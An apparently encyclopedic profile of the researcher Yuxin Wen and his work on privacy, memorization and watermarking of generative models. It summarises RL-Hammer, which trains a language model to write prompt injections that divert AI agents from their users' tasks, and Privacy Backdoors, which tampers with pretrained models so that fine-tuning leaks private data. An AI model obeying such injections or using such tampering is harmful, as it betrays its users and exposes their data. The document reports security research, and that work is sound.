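# Yuxin Wen: research on privacy, watermarking and the security of generative models

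## Yuxin Wen's training, collaborators and career

Yuxin Wen is a machine learning researcher who works on the privacy and security of generative models, which produce images, video and text. His best-known works, both from 2023, are Tree-Ring, a watermark hidden in the random noise from which an image generator starts, and PEZ, a method that finds text prompts by gradient descent. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Tom Goldstein, and defended his dissertation on 5 November 2025. His papers, the university's pages and his Hugging Face profile do not list his earlier education or current employer.

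The computer science bibliography dblp also lists papers by other people named Yuxin Wen, on 3D shape reconstruction, hospital stays and machine wear.

### The dissertation

Wen presented his proposal, *Towards Private and Trustworthy Generative Models*, on 9 April 2025. Its abstract (Wen, 2025) sets out three problems: attributing generated content to its source, finding models' weak points, and detecting when a model has memorized its training data. He had already finished one piece of work on each: Tree-Ring on attribution, PEZ on weak points, and a 2024 paper on memorization in image generators.

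By the defence seven months later, Wen had expanded the middle part. In the proposal, Wen planned to expose vulnerabilities through "efficient discrete optimization", which describes PEZ. In the defence abstract, Wen instead wrote "automatic red-teaming", an automated search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and added a second project, RL-Hammer, whose paper had appeared the month before. RL-Hammer trains a language model to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. The university's archive entry for *Towards Private and Trustworthy Generative Models* has the defence abstract, which still calls the work a "proposal".

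Wen's first papers, from 2022, do not appear in either abstract. They mostly concern attacks on federated learning, in which users keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The dissertation therefore covers the second half of his doctoral research better than the first.

### Collaborators at Maryland

The University of Maryland's page on Goldstein's group lists Wen's field as "Computer vision, AI safety". Machine learning papers usually list the main contributor first and the supervisor last. In dblp's list, Wen is first author of twelve papers from the Maryland years, and Goldstein co-wrote ten of them.

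Jonas Geiping, then a postdoctoral researcher in the group, co-wrote seven of the twelve papers. He is listed directly after Wen on the earliest, *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. Geiping later joined the faculty of the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Micah Goldblum, a former doctoral student in mathematics with the group, co-wrote the first five papers, from the federated learning attacks to PEZ.

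John Kirchenbauer and Neel Jain were fellow students of Wen's. Kirchenbauer's publication list marks Wen and Jain as joint first authors of PEZ, and Kirchenbauer and Geiping as joint first authors of *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Wen is third of six authors on that text-watermarking paper, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2023. Tree-Ring, the group's image watermark from the same year, is mainly Wen's work, with Wen as sole first author, followed by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Goldstein. Jain led three 2023 papers on which Wen was third author. One proposed a self-supervised way to evaluate language models, another tested simple defences against hostile prompts, and *NEFTune* improved the fine-tuning of language models by adding noise to their embeddings.

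Wen worked with new collaborators in 2024. Nicholas Carlini was last author of Wen's *Privacy Backdoors*. Wen had earlier used Carlini's technique for spotting memorized images as a baseline. Wen also joined a larger team that tested how well image watermarks survive attack, and ML Anthology's page on Tom Goldstein lists Wen as a co-author of the report on a 2024 competition in removing such watermarks.

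### Work with companies

Wen held four internships during his doctorate, at Sony AI, Apple, Google and Meta, and each led to a first-author paper. Footnotes in the papers mention the internships but do not give their dates, so only the order of publication is certain.

At Sony AI he worked with Lingjuan Lyu. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists both Wen and Yuchen Liu of Zhejiang University as interns there. The paper became the memorization part of Wen's dissertation, although Goldstein is not an author.

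The Apple project aimed to make vision-language models faster. These models split an image and a text into tokens, the units they process. One widely used model, LLaVA-v1.5, uses 576 tokens for a single image, while the questions in common benchmarks average fewer than 70. The computation required for attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, grows with the square of the number of tokens. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Vision-Language Models by Summarizing Visual Tokens into Compact Registers*, append a few trainable tokens, called registers, after the image tokens. The first three layers of the language model process all the tokens. The method then discards the image tokens, and the remaining layers, about nine tenths of the model, process only the registers and the text. The training objective does not explicitly reward copying image content into the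 registers, but the model learns to do it, presumably because its later layers have no other access to the image.

Replacing 576 image tokens with eight registers lowered the average score over twelve benchmarks by less than 4%. It also cut training time by 43% and let the model handle about 3.3 times as many requests in the same time. The best earlier method, FastV, discards the image tokens that receive the least attention. It did about as well down to 256 or 128 tokens, but deteriorated quickly below that. Co-author Sachin Mehta did this work at Apple and had moved to Meta by publication.

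Wen's relationship with Genmo, the company behind the video generator Mochi, is less clear. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists Jim Wu and Ajay Jain of Genmo as coauthors but mentions no internship. Wen and colleagues studied whether video models could skip most of their attention computation, which takes up about 60% of the total in Mochi. Although most of the attention weights look negligible, dropping even the lowest 10% visibly spoiled the videos. Testing one layer at a time, the researchers traced the damage to layers 44 and 45. When they left those two intact, they could drop 70% of the weights in the other layers and still get reasonable output.

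They could not explain why the two layers differ, because those layers' attention patterns look like the other layers'. But in a variant of Mochi with the same weakness, they reset and retrained the last four layers, and dropping 20% of the weights there then did no harm. The evidence for all this is sample videos from a few prompts, with quality judged by eye.

Wen returned to privacy and security in his last two internships. At Google he worked with Chiyuan Zhang and others. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model that has learned a person's name from pictures can recall it from a written description, and the reverse. RL-Hammer came out of his internship at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and its co-authors include Kamalika Chaudhuri and Chuan Guo.

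### Stated views on AI risk

Wen's views on the dangers of AI have to be inferred from his technical writing. In his dissertation abstract, he writes that generative AI has "transformative capabilities" and also brings "critical challenges to security and trustworthiness", which call for more care as models grow more powerful. The abstract covers harms from products already in use: images of unknown origin, leaked or copied training data, and agents that obey a stranger's instructions. It does not mention loss of human control over AI or the pace of development.

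In the Google study, Wen and colleagues link memorization to privacy and copyright, and are thinking of personal assistants trained on their users' emails and photographs. The Sony paper adds the legal risk to companies whose models reproduce proprietary images.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue that models that resist prompt injection in published tests look robust only because the attacks were weak, and that existing benchmarks may therefore understate the risk. They propose making strong automated attacks a routine part of evaluation, and they released their code, which attackers as well as defenders can use. This approach is usual in computer security research and fits most of Wen's work. Several of the papers build an attack to show that a protection is weaker than it seemed.

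### Tokens, diffusion models and error rates

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Whole texts and images can have embeddings too. Searching for prompts automatically is difficult largely because tokens can't change by tiny amounts in any direction, as embeddings can, and can only be swapped for other tokens.

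A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. In training, the developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ increases, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step $T$. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in the mixture.

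Generation reverses this process, starting from $x_T$, an array of random numbers called the *initial noise*. At each step, the network predicts the noise. Substituting that prediction for $\epsilon$ in the equation above and solving for $x_0$ gives a rough estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$.

The sampler then mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before and repeats the procedure, typically around 50 times:

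$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

This version, called DDIM, adds no randomness after the initial noise, so for a given model and settings, that noise and the prompt completely determine the picture. Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, do all this on a compressed representation and convert it to pixels at the end.

The prompt comes in through a comparison. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the embedding $e_p$ of the user's prompt and one with the embedding $e_\emptyset$ of an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $s$:

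$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$

The term in the large brackets represents the text's influence. For ordinary prompts this influence is modest, and the initial noise still affects the image considerably. Wen and colleagues observe that different prompts starting from the same noise often give images with similar layouts and colours. Tree-Ring relies on this persistence of the initial noise, while the memorization detector looks for prompts whose influence is unusually strong.

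Detectors of this kind give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold as positive. The *true positive rate* is the share of positive cases flagged, and the *false positive rate* is the share of negative cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

The Sony experiment used 500 prompts known to reproduce training images and 2,000 prompts presumed harmless. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, or 20 false alarms, the detector caught 380 of the 500 memorized prompts (76%) after one denoising step on one image.

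*AUC* is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate, and it measures performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same detector had an AUC of 0.960.

AUC can make a method look better than it is, because it also counts thresholds that nobody would use. One baseline in the experiment generates several images from a prompt and checks how alike they are. Increasing the number of images from four to sixteen raised its AUC from 0.878 to 0.934, but its true positive rate at 1% false positives went from 52.5% to 52.3%, so all of the gain came at higher false positive rates.

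Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when positives are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are memorized, a detector with the rates above would find 76 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

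## How models leak and repeat their training data

Wen has worked on three ways training data can leak, known as data reconstruction, membership inference and memorization. Suppose several hospitals jointly train a model on patient scans. In data reconstruction, someone who sees the messages exchanged during training might rebuild a scan from them. In membership inference, someone who can only query the finished model might work out that a particular patient's scan was in the training data, which is sensitive in itself if all the patients had the same disease. In memorization, a model that generates images might produce a near-copy of a scan in response to the right prompt. These problems need separate tests, because a model that never repeats its training data can still reveal whose data went into it.

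### Recovering users' data in federated learning

In federated learning, a user sends the server a *gradient*, which specifies how the model's parameters should change to fit that user's data better. A gradient computed from a single image contains enough information to rebuild the image, at least roughly. An attacker can start from a random image and adjust it until it produces the same gradient.

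Averaging gradients over many images seemed to solve this, because it mixes the information from each one. With *secure aggregation*, the server receives only the combined update from a group of users. Attacks at the time worked on single images or small batches, and earlier research suggested that averaging over as few as 32 images might stop them.

Most of that research assumed a server that follows the rules and only studies what it receives. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest server that alters the model's parameters before sending it out. Earlier attacks of this kind often needed conspicuous changes to the model's architecture, but this one changes only the parameters in the last layer.

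The server first picks a class, such as goldfish, and sets the last layer so that the model gives that class almost zero probability for every image. Goldfish images then cause large errors and make up nearly all of the averaged gradient. If a batch contains several goldfish, the server also picks one feature that the last layer reads and sets a cut-off, so that only goldfish images with a feature value below it cause large errors. With the right cut-off, only one image does, and the averaged gradient is essentially that image's gradient.

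If the same users take part in every round, as hospitals might, the server can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the batch. It learns the average feature value of the images from the gradient and sets the cut-off there, which excludes about half of them. Isolating one image from a batch of 256 took about eight rounds, even when all 256 belonged to the same class, and real training can run for more than 100 rounds.

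A server that meets each user only once, as with mobile phones, has to estimate the feature's distribution from other users. It then places the cut-off so that, on average, one of a user's $n$ images in the class falls below it. The chance that exactly one does is

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}\ \geq\ \frac{1}{e}\approx 37\%$$

In the experiment, 39% of attempts isolated exactly one image.

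After isolating a gradient, an attacker must still reconstruct the picture from it, and the picture's quality depends on the reconstruction method. With one method for vision transformers, a common type of image model, pictures recovered from batches of 256 were nearly as clear as those recovered from single images, but the method required removing two standard components from the model's first block. All the experiments were on image classification.

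The attack catches unusual images most easily, because they lie at the edge of the feature's range. People under-represented in the data may therefore have the least protection. Wen and colleagues consider the best defence to be local differential privacy, in which the user's device limits how much each example can affect the gradient and adds noise before sending the gradient. Enough noise stops the attack but tends to make the model less accurate.

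### Membership inference

Models are usually more confident about examples they were trained on. But confidence alone is a poor test of whether an image was in the training data, because some images are so easy that any model recognizes them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore developed a comparison called the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA.

The attacker trains many *shadow models* in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a large dataset. For any given record, about half of the shadow models have trained on it and half have not. The attacker notes each one's confidence in the record's correct label, and fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not. The last step is to query the target model and compare how well its rescaled confidence $c$ fits the two curves:

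$$\frac{p(c \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{p(c \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

LiRA queries the target model with the record itself or with simple variations of it. For an ordinary record, one among tens of thousands, the model would respond in much the same way if it had not trained on that record, so the query reveals little. *Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) instead optimizes the query, altering the image so that shadow models trained on the original respond as differently as possible from those that were not.

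Optimizing a query can easily overfit it to the shadow models. A small colour image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, so with only a few dozen shadow models, the optimizer can find a query that perfectly separates those trained on the image from those that weren't, but is useless on the target model. The researchers therefore start from the original image, allow only slight changes, and use a few randomly chosen shadow models at each step. They average the results of ten such queries.

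They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 64 shadow models. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 22.0% of members, compared with 17.8% for LiRA. Random changes of the same size brought no gain, so the improvement comes from the optimization. When the attacker had no shadow models trained on the record, which is more realistic with many records to check, the method identified 12.6% of members, compared with 9.9% for LiRA. The ten queries took 2.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 for LiRA, not counting the time to train the shadow models, which both attacks need.

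These modest gains don't make the test reliable enough for an accusation. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records are members, and a test catches 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It would correctly flag 200 members but also flag 990 of the 99,000 non-members, so about five in six accusations would be wrong. The same error rates look far better in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with roughly 550 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, because about half the test images were members. If the hypothetical test still caught 20% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, it would make only 99 wrong accusations.

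Wen and colleagues had legal uses in mind, such as checking whether a company has deleted someone's data, where wrong accusations matter a great deal. They also tested differential privacy as a defence. Even with a very loose privacy setting, the optimized queries caught only 1.8% of members and LiRA only 1.2%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 44%.

### Tampered pre-trained models

Most developers download a large model and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on their own data, rather than train one from scratch. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed that whoever supplies the model can make it easier to detect whether particular records were in that private data. Before uploading the model, the attacker alters its parameters so that fine-tuning leaves a clearer trace of the chosen records. The attacker later queries the victim's fine-tuned model and runs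 a membership test, which checks whether those records were used in training. The attacker must already have the records, so the test reveals only whether the victim used them.

The table gives the share of members correctly identified at a 1% false positive rate. CLIP is a model that links images and text, and GPT-Neo is a small language model.

| Model and private data | Fine-tuning method | Ordinary download | Tampered download |
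|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | Full | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | Full | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | Full | 2.4% | 93.3% |

LoRA and QLoRA use fewer computing resources because they train only a small set of added parameters. They weakened the attack considerably but made the model slightly worse.

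The victim would have little reason to suspect tampering. After full fine-tuning, the tampered CLIP model classified 74.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary one, and the tampered and ordinary versions of GPT-Neo predicted text equally well. The attack also detected about 66% of other personal records of the same kind that had not been chosen as targets.

The language results probably overstate the risk for data that appears only once, because the researchers put each personal record into the training text ten times. The main language model was small, with 125 million parameters, but the attack also worked on models of up to 2.7 billion. Wen and colleagues suggest that, as a first precaution, developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a model's file. Checksums would expose a doctored copy of a well-known model, but they would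 not help if the original publisher were dishonest.

### Detecting memorized images

Given a memorized prompt, an image generator produces the same training image from nearly every initial noise, which suggests that the text overrides the noise. In the Sony study, Wen and colleagues built a detector that measures how strong this effect is.

At each denoising step, the detector subtracts the noise prediction made without the prompt from the one made with it, measures the size of the difference, and averages it over the steps:

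$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps measured. A prompt counts as memorized if $d$ is above a chosen threshold. (The paper has "beneath" at this point, but its own data show that memorized prompts score higher.)

The check adds almost no computation because the generator already computes both predictions. Checking one step of one image takes 0.2 seconds, while the older approach of comparing sixteen finished images takes about 40. Waiting for ten steps raises the true positive rate from 76% to 94.4%, with the false positive rate still at 1%. Using only the first step of four images gives 91.2%. Prompts that reproduce only a template, with the same layout but different colours or details, tend to score lower than those that yield exact copies.

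The original argument for the detector was mostly intuitive. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, supplied a mathematical one, assuming an idealized model that makes the best possible predictions. At the first step the input is pure noise. Without a prompt, the best guess at the finished image is therefore close to $\mu$, the average of all training images. With a memorized prompt, the guess is already close to the training image $x^\star$. Once the sampler has exaggerated the difference by the factor $s$, the combined guess is roughly

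$$\mu+s\,(x^\star-\mu)$$

This overshoots the training image and pushes the next input strongly towards it. From then on, even the prediction without the prompt moves towards the training image, because the prompt has already shaped its input. At any step, ranking prompts by the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt gives the same order as Wen's measure.

The same analysis shows that the measure could mislead, because a small gap may mean either that the prompt has little influence or that both predictions have already arrived at the training image. The second possibility matters mainly late in the process. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) similarly argues that detectors relying on size fail when little noise remains, and that they should also consider the direction of the predictions. This is less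 of a problem for Wen's detector when used as intended, since it relies mainly on the first few steps. The detector remains a standard point of comparison. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses it as one of three baselines in tests with 500 memorized prompts, 500 other prompts and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

The test data is also open to some doubt. Wen's 500 memorized prompts came from a collection by the researcher Ryan Webster. Kim and colleagues generated twenty images from each of 446 prompts from the same source, and only 135 prompts ever closely reproduced the training image paired with them. Some of the others reproduce a different training image or only a template, and different settings may explain more of the gap. But Wen's paper describes all 500 as passing the same similarity threshold, which is hard to reconcile fully with Kim's result. The detection rates may therefore partly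 reflect how well the detector recognizes prompts on Webster's list, rather than how well it detects confirmed copying.

### Changing the prompt or the training

The detector can also show which words are responsible. Let $\mathcal{L}(x_t,e)$ be the size of the difference between the two predictions at step $t$, for a prompt embedding $e$. The score of token $i$ is the average sensitivity of that difference to the token's embedding $e^i$:

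$$SS_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_{e^i}\mathcal{L}(x_t,e)\big\|_2$$

In the examples shown, changing the two highest-scoring tokens stopped the copying, while much larger changes elsewhere in the prompt did not. Removing an artist's name, for instance, could leave the copy intact. The highest-scoring tokens are sometimes symbols or words that look trivial. A service could point them out and ask the user to rephrase.

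A service could also fix the prompt automatically. Before generation starts, the method adjusts the prompt's embedding to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ at the first step, and stops at a set target so that the prompt keeps most of its meaning. This takes up to six seconds and extra memory, but the service would need it only for prompts the detector flags.

A second fix temporarily skips an image-caption pair during training if the model's predictions with and without the caption differ by more than a threshold, on the assumption that the model has already memorized the pair. Training normally needs only the prediction with the caption, so computing the other one adds about 10% to the training time, which rose from nine hours to ten in the experiment.

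To test both fixes, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others. Both fixes reduced copying while keeping the pictures closer to the prompts than the best earlier method did, which inserts random tokens into the prompt. Stricter settings for either fix reduce copying further, but the pictures match the prompts less well.

### The goldfish loss

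Language models copy for a different reason. In training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the *loss* measures how badly it does. If a passage appears often enough, the model can learn every prediction in it and then recite the whole. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave some tokens out of the loss:

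$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}G_i\,\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

$L$ is the length of the text, $G_i$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for the rest, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. The method drops one token in $k$ on average, and $k$ is usually 3 or 4. The dropped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each dropped token without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

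Small chances of error on each token compound over a long passage. A model that predicts each token of a memorized passage with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If the probability drops to 0.95 for every third token, that falls to about 1%.

The same passage often appears on many web pages, and if the method dropped different tokens from each copy, the model would eventually learn all of it. The method therefore decides whether to drop a token by a fixed calculation on the 13 tokens before it, so that it drops the same tokens from every copy. A much shorter context would interfere with learning common phrases. With seven tokens, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

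In an extreme test, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the ordinary loss, but it memorized none when trained with the goldfish loss at $k=4$. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each, into the training data of a smaller model. When trained with the goldfish loss at $k=3$ or $k=4$, this model reproduced little more of the passages than a model that had not been trained on them.

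Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the model isn't trained to predict dropped tokens, so at $k=4$ it has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn to predict 20 billion of them.

The protection covers only word-for-word copying. The goldfish model's continuations of the articles scored 75% on similarity in meaning, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model not trained on them, so paraphrases can still leak. Membership inference also still works. One attack compares how predictable a text is to the model with how well the text compresses. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 88.5% of the repeated passages at $k=4$ and 69.5% at $k=3$. Hans and colleagues say the method comes with no guarantee, and they leave open how well it would work on much larger models.

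### Leakage between images and text

For the Google study of recall across images and text, Wen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a name, a set of generated photographs and matching written descriptions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name the people from either photographs or descriptions, then tested it on new examples of both.

Facts transferred between photographs and descriptions, but unevenly. In one series of runs, where the models also learned each person's favourite number, those that learned names from photographs identified 62% to 68% of the people from descriptions, while those that learned from descriptions identified only about 35% from photographs. Both identified everyone when tested on the kind of material they had trained on. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much when they were tested on the other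 kind. Adding captioned pictures of other invented people narrowed the gap, while adding ordinary captioned photographs did not.

Deletion was also uneven. The researchers tried to make a model forget names by training it further with wrong ones. When they taught it names from photographs and then trained it on descriptions paired with wrong names, it largely stopped identifying people from descriptions but still recognized most of the photographs. A company that tested only with descriptions could wrongly conclude that it had deleted someone's data.

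In a last experiment, they printed each person's favourite number on the training photographs, as a stand-in for private details such as a social security number. The model was trained only to name the person, so the number was irrelevant to its task. Attempts to extract the numbers from the model nearly always failed, but after 100 passes through the data, a membership test could distinguish a person's real number from someone else's with an AUC of about 0.70. The researchers recommend removing personal details from training images even when those details are irrelevant to the task.

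## Watermarks for generated images and text

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated content that a detector can find but people do not notice. Most image watermarks slightly alter a finished picture. Wen worked on two methods that instead add the watermark during generation, by biasing the random choices that language models and diffusion models make. Someone with the right key can later detect this bias.

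### The green-list watermark for text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and samples the next token from them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before the sampling. The previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If several tokens would do about equally well, the bonus usually leads the model to pick a green one. If only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", its score is so far ahead that the bonus changes little.

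The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require the language model. If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, ordinary text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. The detector measures the excess in standard deviations, where $|s|_G$ is the number it finds:

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Ordinary text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens has a $z$-score of about 5.7, and ordinary text would score that high by chance roughly once in 130 million texts.

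Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag texts with a $z$ above 4, which gives about three false positives per 100,000. In a test, watermarked 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of these texts. It mostly missed predictable text, including passages the model recited from memory. A human article can cause a false alarm if it keeps using a green pair such as "Barack Obama", because each repeat raises its score. Counting each pair only once avoids this.

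The settings $\gamma$ and $\delta$ control the trade-off between detectability and text quality. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives a formula that uses these settings to predict the share of green tokens, and its predictions closely matched the output of several language models.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark but seldom erases it, because people and models both tend to reuse fragments of the original. If green tokens remain a fraction $\varepsilon$ more common than chance, the length needed to reach a given $z$ is

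$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detection threshold is a z-score of 4, detecting the watermark takes 768 tokens when the text has 25% more green tokens than expected by chance. Halving that excess quadruples the number of tokens needed, to 3,072.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and a specialized paraphrasing model rewrite watermarked texts. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. Volunteers who tried to remove the watermark were more successful than the models, and the detector needed about 800 tokens of their rewritten text on average to find it at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The watermark may therefore still be detectable in a rewritten essay, but probably not in a rewritten email or social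 media post.

### How Tree-Ring works

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, applied the same idea to diffusion models, where the random choice is the initial noise. The noise must still resemble ordinary Gaussian noise, or the pictures get worse. Wen and colleagues therefore put the key in its Fourier transform, which describes an array as a sum of waves. The broadest waves are at the centre of the transform and finer ones are further out. Tree-Ring overwrites a small disc $M$ around the centre with a key $k^*$ and leaves the rest random:

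$$\mathcal{F}(x_T)_i=\begin{cases}k^*_i & i\in M\\ \text{random Gaussian value} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Transforming this back gives the initial noise, and the generator then runs as usual. The watermark slightly changes the picture's layout but adds nothing to the finished picture.

To check an image, the model's owner has to work back to the noise. Since DDIM adds no randomness along the way, the owner can retrace its steps approximately. The network's noise prediction changes little from one step to the next, so the prediction at step $t$ can serve for the noisier step after it:

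$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is again the rough estimate of the finished image. Repeating the step leads to an estimate of the initial noise, $x'_T$. The owner usually doesn't know the prompt and uses an empty one, but the estimate is still good enough. The detector then measures the average distance to the key and flags the image if it is small:

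$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|k^*_i-\mathcal{F}(x'_T)_i\big|$$

A second version of the test gives a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the key at least this closely. It assumes that the noise recovered from an unmarked image is Gaussian, with a variance $\sigma^2$ that it estimates from the image. The score

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}\big|k^*_i-\mathcal{F}(x'_T)_i\big|^2$$

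then follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi-squared, and the p-value is the chance of a score of $\eta$ or lower.

In one example, an anime picture of a dog in a national park had a p-value of 0.27 without the watermark and $3.73\times10^{-60}$ with it. After a large change in brightness, the watermarked picture's p-value was still $7.41\times10^{-16}$. Wen and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with a histogram, which can't confirm it for events this rare. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the match is clearly far too close to be chance.

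Text detection needs only the rule for making the lists, but Tree-Ring detection needs the image model itself. Attackers therefore can't check whether they have removed the mark, and news organizations and social media platforms have to rely on the model's owner to check images for them.

### Choosing the key

Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle. A pattern of concentric rings, each with a constant value, should therefore look the same after any rotation. Wen and colleagues found that such properties largely carry over from the picture to the recovered noise, and they compared three kinds of key:

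- *Zeros* fills the disc with zeros. Shifting, cropping or rescaling the picture should not affect it, but it is unlike Gaussian noise, and it allows only one key.
- *Rand* fills the disc with Gaussian values. It changes the noise least and allows many keys, but rotation scrambles it.
- *Rings* draws one Gaussian value for each ring, as a compromise.

They tested the keys on Stable Diffusion v2, with 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images in each run. The six manipulations were a 75° rotation, heavy JPEG compression, cropping with rescaling, blur, added noise and a change in brightness. The averages in the table also include the unaltered images, and the true positive rate is measured at a 1% false positive rate. FID measures image quality, and lower scores are better. Unmarked images scored 25.29. RivaGAN is an earlier method that uses a neural network to add the mark to the finished image.

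| Watermark | AUC after rotation | Average AUC | Average true positive rate | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-Ring, Zeros | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.715 | 26.56 |
| Tree-Ring, Rand | 0.486 | 0.918 | 0.702 | 25.47 |
| Tree-Ring, Rings | 0.935 | 0.975 | 0.694 | 25.93 |
| RivaGAN | 0.173 | 0.854 | 0.448 | 24.51 |

Wen and colleagues prefer the Rings key, which has the best average AUC, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected slightly fewer images than the other two keys. That detection rate includes unaltered images, nearly all of which it detected. For the six manipulations alone, the rate was only about 64%. RivaGAN had the best FID, so the FID scores don't show that Tree-Ring does less damage to image quality.

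### Giving each user a key

Wen and colleagues left open whether a company could trace an image to the person who made it by giving each user a separate key. In *RingID*, Ci, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that with only 32 keys, Tree-Ring identified the right one for 79% of unaltered images and 2% of rotated ones. With 2,048 keys, the figures were 20% and zero.

This was surprising because Tree-Ring had seemed to withstand rotation. Ci and colleagues traced the earlier result to an unintended side effect. When Tree-Ring turns the key back into noise, the result contains complex numbers, and the software keeps only their real part. This distorts the pattern, but it also brings every marked image closer to its key, by about 13% on average in a simplified case. The shift helps separate marked images from unmarked ones, even after rotation, but it doesn't help tell keys apart because it affects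 them all equally.

The rings themselves gave almost no protection against rotation. They were slightly off-centre and jagged, and much of their signal lay in the corners of the noise array, which rotation cuts off. Consistent with this, a re-implementation described in *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) matched the original on unaltered images, but its AUC after rotation was 0.463, no better than guessing.

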